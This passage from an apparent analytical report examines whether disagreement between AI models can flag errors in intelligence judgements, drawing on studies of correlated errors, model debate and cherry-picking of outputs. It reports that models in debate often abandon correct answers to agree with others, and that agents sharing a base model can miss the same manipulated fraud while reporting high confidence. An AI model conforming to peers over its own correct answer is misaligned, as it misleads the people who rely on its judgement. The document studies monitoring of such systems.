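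Marking is the most similar of these tasks to an analyst's work, because it requires judging a written text. All three models made the same mistake on 89 answers, so disagreement between them exposed fewer than half of GPT's 154 errors.

Liu found that when all four models got a science question wrong in the same way, the cause was usually a shared convention. For example, the models all gave a result in the unit that textbooks normally use, or linked a feature in a star's light to its most common explanation. An analyst might recognise the second mistake, since Pfaff feared the same habit of choosing the usual explanation in intelligence work.

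### A second model or the same one again

Asking one model the same question several times is cheaper than running two models, and variation in its answers is also a warning. But a model that is confidently wrong tends to repeat its mistake. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.47 between models from different families. With an error rate of 20 per cent, the rule above gives detection rates of about 26 per cent for repeated answers and 42 per cent for models from different families.

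*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compared the two methods on standard tests. One method checked whether a second model, asked once, gave the same answer as the first. The other measured how much the first model's answers varied in meaning when it was asked ten times. The figures show how often a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so a useless signal would score 50 per cent.

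| | General knowledge | Trivia, with a text to read | Trivia, from memory | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model, asked once | 76% | 78% | 79% | 90% |
| First model, asked ten times | 61% | 75% | 80% | 73% |

This comparison favours the second model, because it was always more accurate than the first by more than 5 percentage points. An agency with such a model would normally use it as its main one.

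Hamidieh and colleagues ran a fairer test with five small models of similar size. They compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five, so the total number of answers was the same. Adding the disagreement between models improved the warning on average. The gain was largest, at 15 points on the same scale, for questions that required facts from several documents. Even among the 5 per cent of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than right ones did. A second model can therefore sometimes catch a confident error that asking the first model again would miss.

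The improvement was small in school mathematics, where Gorbett and Jana's second model had done best. This may be because that model was simply better at mathematics, or because Hamidieh and colleagues compared whole written answers, which can look quite different even when both are correct. Disagreement between models was also a poor guide to the quality of summaries, because a text can have many good summaries. An agency should therefore compare answers to specific questions, such as whether troops will cross a border by a certain date, instead of measuring how much two drafts differ.

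### When disagreement only shows that a question is hard

Two studies from finance are less encouraging, and they are relevant because financial forecasts, like intelligence judgements, concern an uncertain future. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) examined 928 forecasts of price changes by seven AI advisors. Their average forecast was wrong by 10.3 percentage points where they disagreed least and by 21.1 points where they disagreed most.

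This is weaker evidence for a warning signal than it appears, because the error of a forecast that no price will change rose almost identically, from 9.9 points to 21.2. The advisors disagreed most about volatile assets, which are hard for anyone to predict and could already be identified from the price history. All seven advisors ran on versions of Google's Gemini with different instructions, so the study cannot show how models from different developers would perform. Its method is still worth copying, because if analysts can already identify the hard questions, a disagreement signal is useful only if it finds errors that their own list would miss.

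*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used seven models from different providers to score company earnings calls on 13 measures. If the models had disagreed because a call was ambiguous, financial analysts should have disagreed about it afterwards too. But the models' disagreement had no significant relation to analysts' disagreement, their forecast errors or three measures of market reaction. Much of it apparently came from how each model tends to score.

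The evidence so far suggests that disagreement between models is a useful warning of possible errors on factual questions and calculations with one right answer. It is unproven for forecasts and interpretations, and none of these studies tested it on intelligence questions.

### Agreement that comes from shared weakness

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, calls this problem "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), its report on AI agents that work together. In one invented example, a bank uses five agents to detect fraud, all fine-tuned from the same base model. Fraudsters find wording that the base model misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree.

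*Scaling Sameness*, a later article by three Gradient Institute researchers, advises organisations to look for unanimous agreement as a possible red flag, especially in ambiguous or novel situations. It says that evidence has begun to confirm what was largely a theoretical concern in 2025. Its main evidence is Kim and colleagues' study of exam questions, but some of the agreement in that study may have arisen because certain questions were hard for every model.

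*JuryProbe* (2026) tested this more directly by having panels of models judge factual claims, some of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. In the two main groups of claims, the panels agreed to accept corrupted claims about 3 and 18 times as often as they would have if the models' errors had been independent. In a third group the ratio was about 55, but the panels made this shared error on only 0.3 per cent of the claims, so a large ratio does not always mean many errors.

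The Institute's advice needs some qualification, because in the worked example agreement still makes an answer slightly more likely to be right. Unanimity alone is therefore not a sign of error, but it is suspicious when experienced analysts are divided on a question and every model gives the same confident answer.

The best way to check for missed errors is to review a random sample of unflagged judgements. If the correlation is 0.6, a sample of 50 should contain about eight errors. Without such a sample, the agency would learn only about errors on which its models disagreed, and would probably overestimate how well the signal works.

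### Objections

Flagging every disagreement can produce too many false alarms. With a correlation of 0.6, 1,000 judgements would produce 128 flags, and the first model would have been right in 64 of those cases. If each review takes three hours, the reviewer would spend 192 hours a year on these false alarms. Reviewers who keep finding no error may start to dismiss flags without reading the evidence.

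The agency can limit the signal to major judgements and choose a threshold that produces no more flags than the reviewer can handle. Liu tested a way to reduce computing in which two models answer first and two more join only if the first pair disagree. In mathematics, this was as accurate as always using four models and took an average of 2.2 answers per question. An agency could use the extra models to decide which flags the reviewer reads first, but it should not let them cancel a flag, because they may share the first model's mistake.

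Some systems let models see one another's answers and debate them. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested this with ten groups made up from three small models. On common-sense questions, two rounds of debate made all ten groups less accurate than a simple vote on their first answers. On a general knowledge test, one mixed group's accuracy fell from 40 to 28 per cent. Debate helped in some cases. On the same test, it raised the accuracy of a group with one of each model from 58 to 63 per cent.

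Models often gave up correct answers to agree with the others. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) also found that models' tendency to be agreeable can end a debate before they reach the right answer, and *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model did better when each corrected its own work alone than when they debated. These studies mostly tested weaker models, and better ones may be less likely to give up correct answers. An agency can avoid relying on that by saving each model's first answer, using only those answers to decide whether to raise a flag, and giving the reviewer any later debate as additional material.

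Averaging or voting can hide a correct minority answer. Three models might put the chance of an invasion at 20, 25 and 75 per cent. Their average is 40 per cent, which Directive 203 calls "unlikely", and a customer who sees only the average would not know that one model rated an invasion likely. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote rejected a correct answer on 14.1 per cent.

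This doesn't mean agencies should trust the minority. With 15 models, one will often be right by luck, and nobody can tell which from the votes. The agency should keep the separate answers and show the reviewer the minority's reasons and sources, because someone can check a report about a blood order, for example, but not a vote.

When models disagree, an official can pick the one that gives the convenient answer. Suppose an official wants to report, wrongly, that an invasion is unlikely. If each of three models has a 20 per cent chance of making that mistake and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one supports the official is 49 per cent. If the three models are identical, it is only 20 per cent. Using different models makes disagreement a more sensitive warning, but it also gives the official more answers to choose from. Rewording the prompt and running the models again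 would provide still more.

This resembles the mistake of choosing Team B's members for their views, but an official can do it in minutes and without anyone knowing. The agency can make it much harder by fixing the following before any model runs:

- the exact model versions, and which one is the challenger
- the wording of the question and the instructions
- the evidence and its closing date
- the number of runs
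- the rule for combining the answers, and the threshold for a flag

The rule for combining answers can change whether agreement appears to be a sign of accuracy. When at least six of Ramdowar's seven advisors agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, the direction of their average forecast was right 53 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent when fewer agreed. But when Ramdowar instead used the direction that most advisors had chosen, accuracy in the second group rose to 54 per cent and the advantage disappeared. An official who could choose the rule after seeing the results could defend either conclusion.

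The system should also save every output automatically, including refusals, failed runs and unused answers. An official could still quote only the shared model's estimate of 25 per cent, but the chair of the coordination meeting would see that the challenger's estimate was 60 per cent.

These records have to be the original output. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) excluded a run of reviews after an audit. In that run, 92 per cent of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited work.

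Even if the models are fixed beforehand, an official could still manipulate the comparison. The official could privately try several models on another system and then nominate one that gives the desired answer, or choose a question that all the models will answer as desired. The office that selects the challenger model should therefore appoint it for a fixed period, such as a year, and the reviewer should be able to reword a question or add evidence.

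### Testing the signal

An agency can test its warning signal on past questions whose answers it now knows. It gives the models the evidence available at the time, runs the full procedure and counts how many wrong answers were flagged, how many correct answers were flagged and how many wrong answers were missed.

As in the test of shared errors, the models may already know how an old case ended. Telling a model to "pretend not to know" an outcome does not reliably reproduce real ignorance, according to research cited by Li and colleagues. The agency can first ask each model about the outcome without giving it any evidence and, much as Spiro did, drop the questions it gets right with suspicious confidence.

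A replay of 300 questions with a 20 per cent error rate would contain about 60 errors. If disagreement between the models flagged 32 per cent of them, the true detection rate could be from about 20 to 44 per cent. That estimate is precise enough to show whether the signal is useful, but not to choose between two similar challengers.

The agency should compare the result with reviewing the same number of judgements at random and with reviewing those that analysts consider hardest, both of which are cheaper. In the worked example, reviewing the flagged 12.8 per cent of judgements catches 32 per cent of the errors, while reviewing as many at random would catch 12.8 per cent. Reviewing the judgements that analysts consider hardest might catch more errors than either.

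Replays contain only the errors that models happened to make. In an exercise, the organisers can plant others, such as a mistranslated order or the kinds of trap suggested earlier for the test of shared errors. They should also include packets with no planted error to measure false alarms.

Song's study shows how such a test can work. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them, according to the study's logs. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Claude at checking Claude's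 work. An agency's own exercise should also compare the mixed pair with two reviews by the stronger model, or the agency may pay for a mix of models when it needs a better one.

Some of the planted errors should be new. The Gradient Institute's report suggests testing its imaginary bank's AI agents on both familiar kinds of fraud and schemes that do not appear in their training data. If the agents sometimes disagree about the familiar kinds but all miss the new ones, they probably share a blind spot. An intelligence agency could have former deception specialists invent the new cases, since they know tricks that have never been made public.

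The exercise should test the reviewer as well as the models. The organisers can mix planted cases into a realistic queue on a separate training network, where no false report can reach a real assessment. They can then measure how many flags the reviewer opens, how long each one takes and how often the reviewer finds the planted error. If the models flag 60 per cent of the planted errors and the reviewer recognises half of those, the whole procedure catches only 30 per cent. Giving the reviewer more time or better access to the original reports may then help more than adding a third model.
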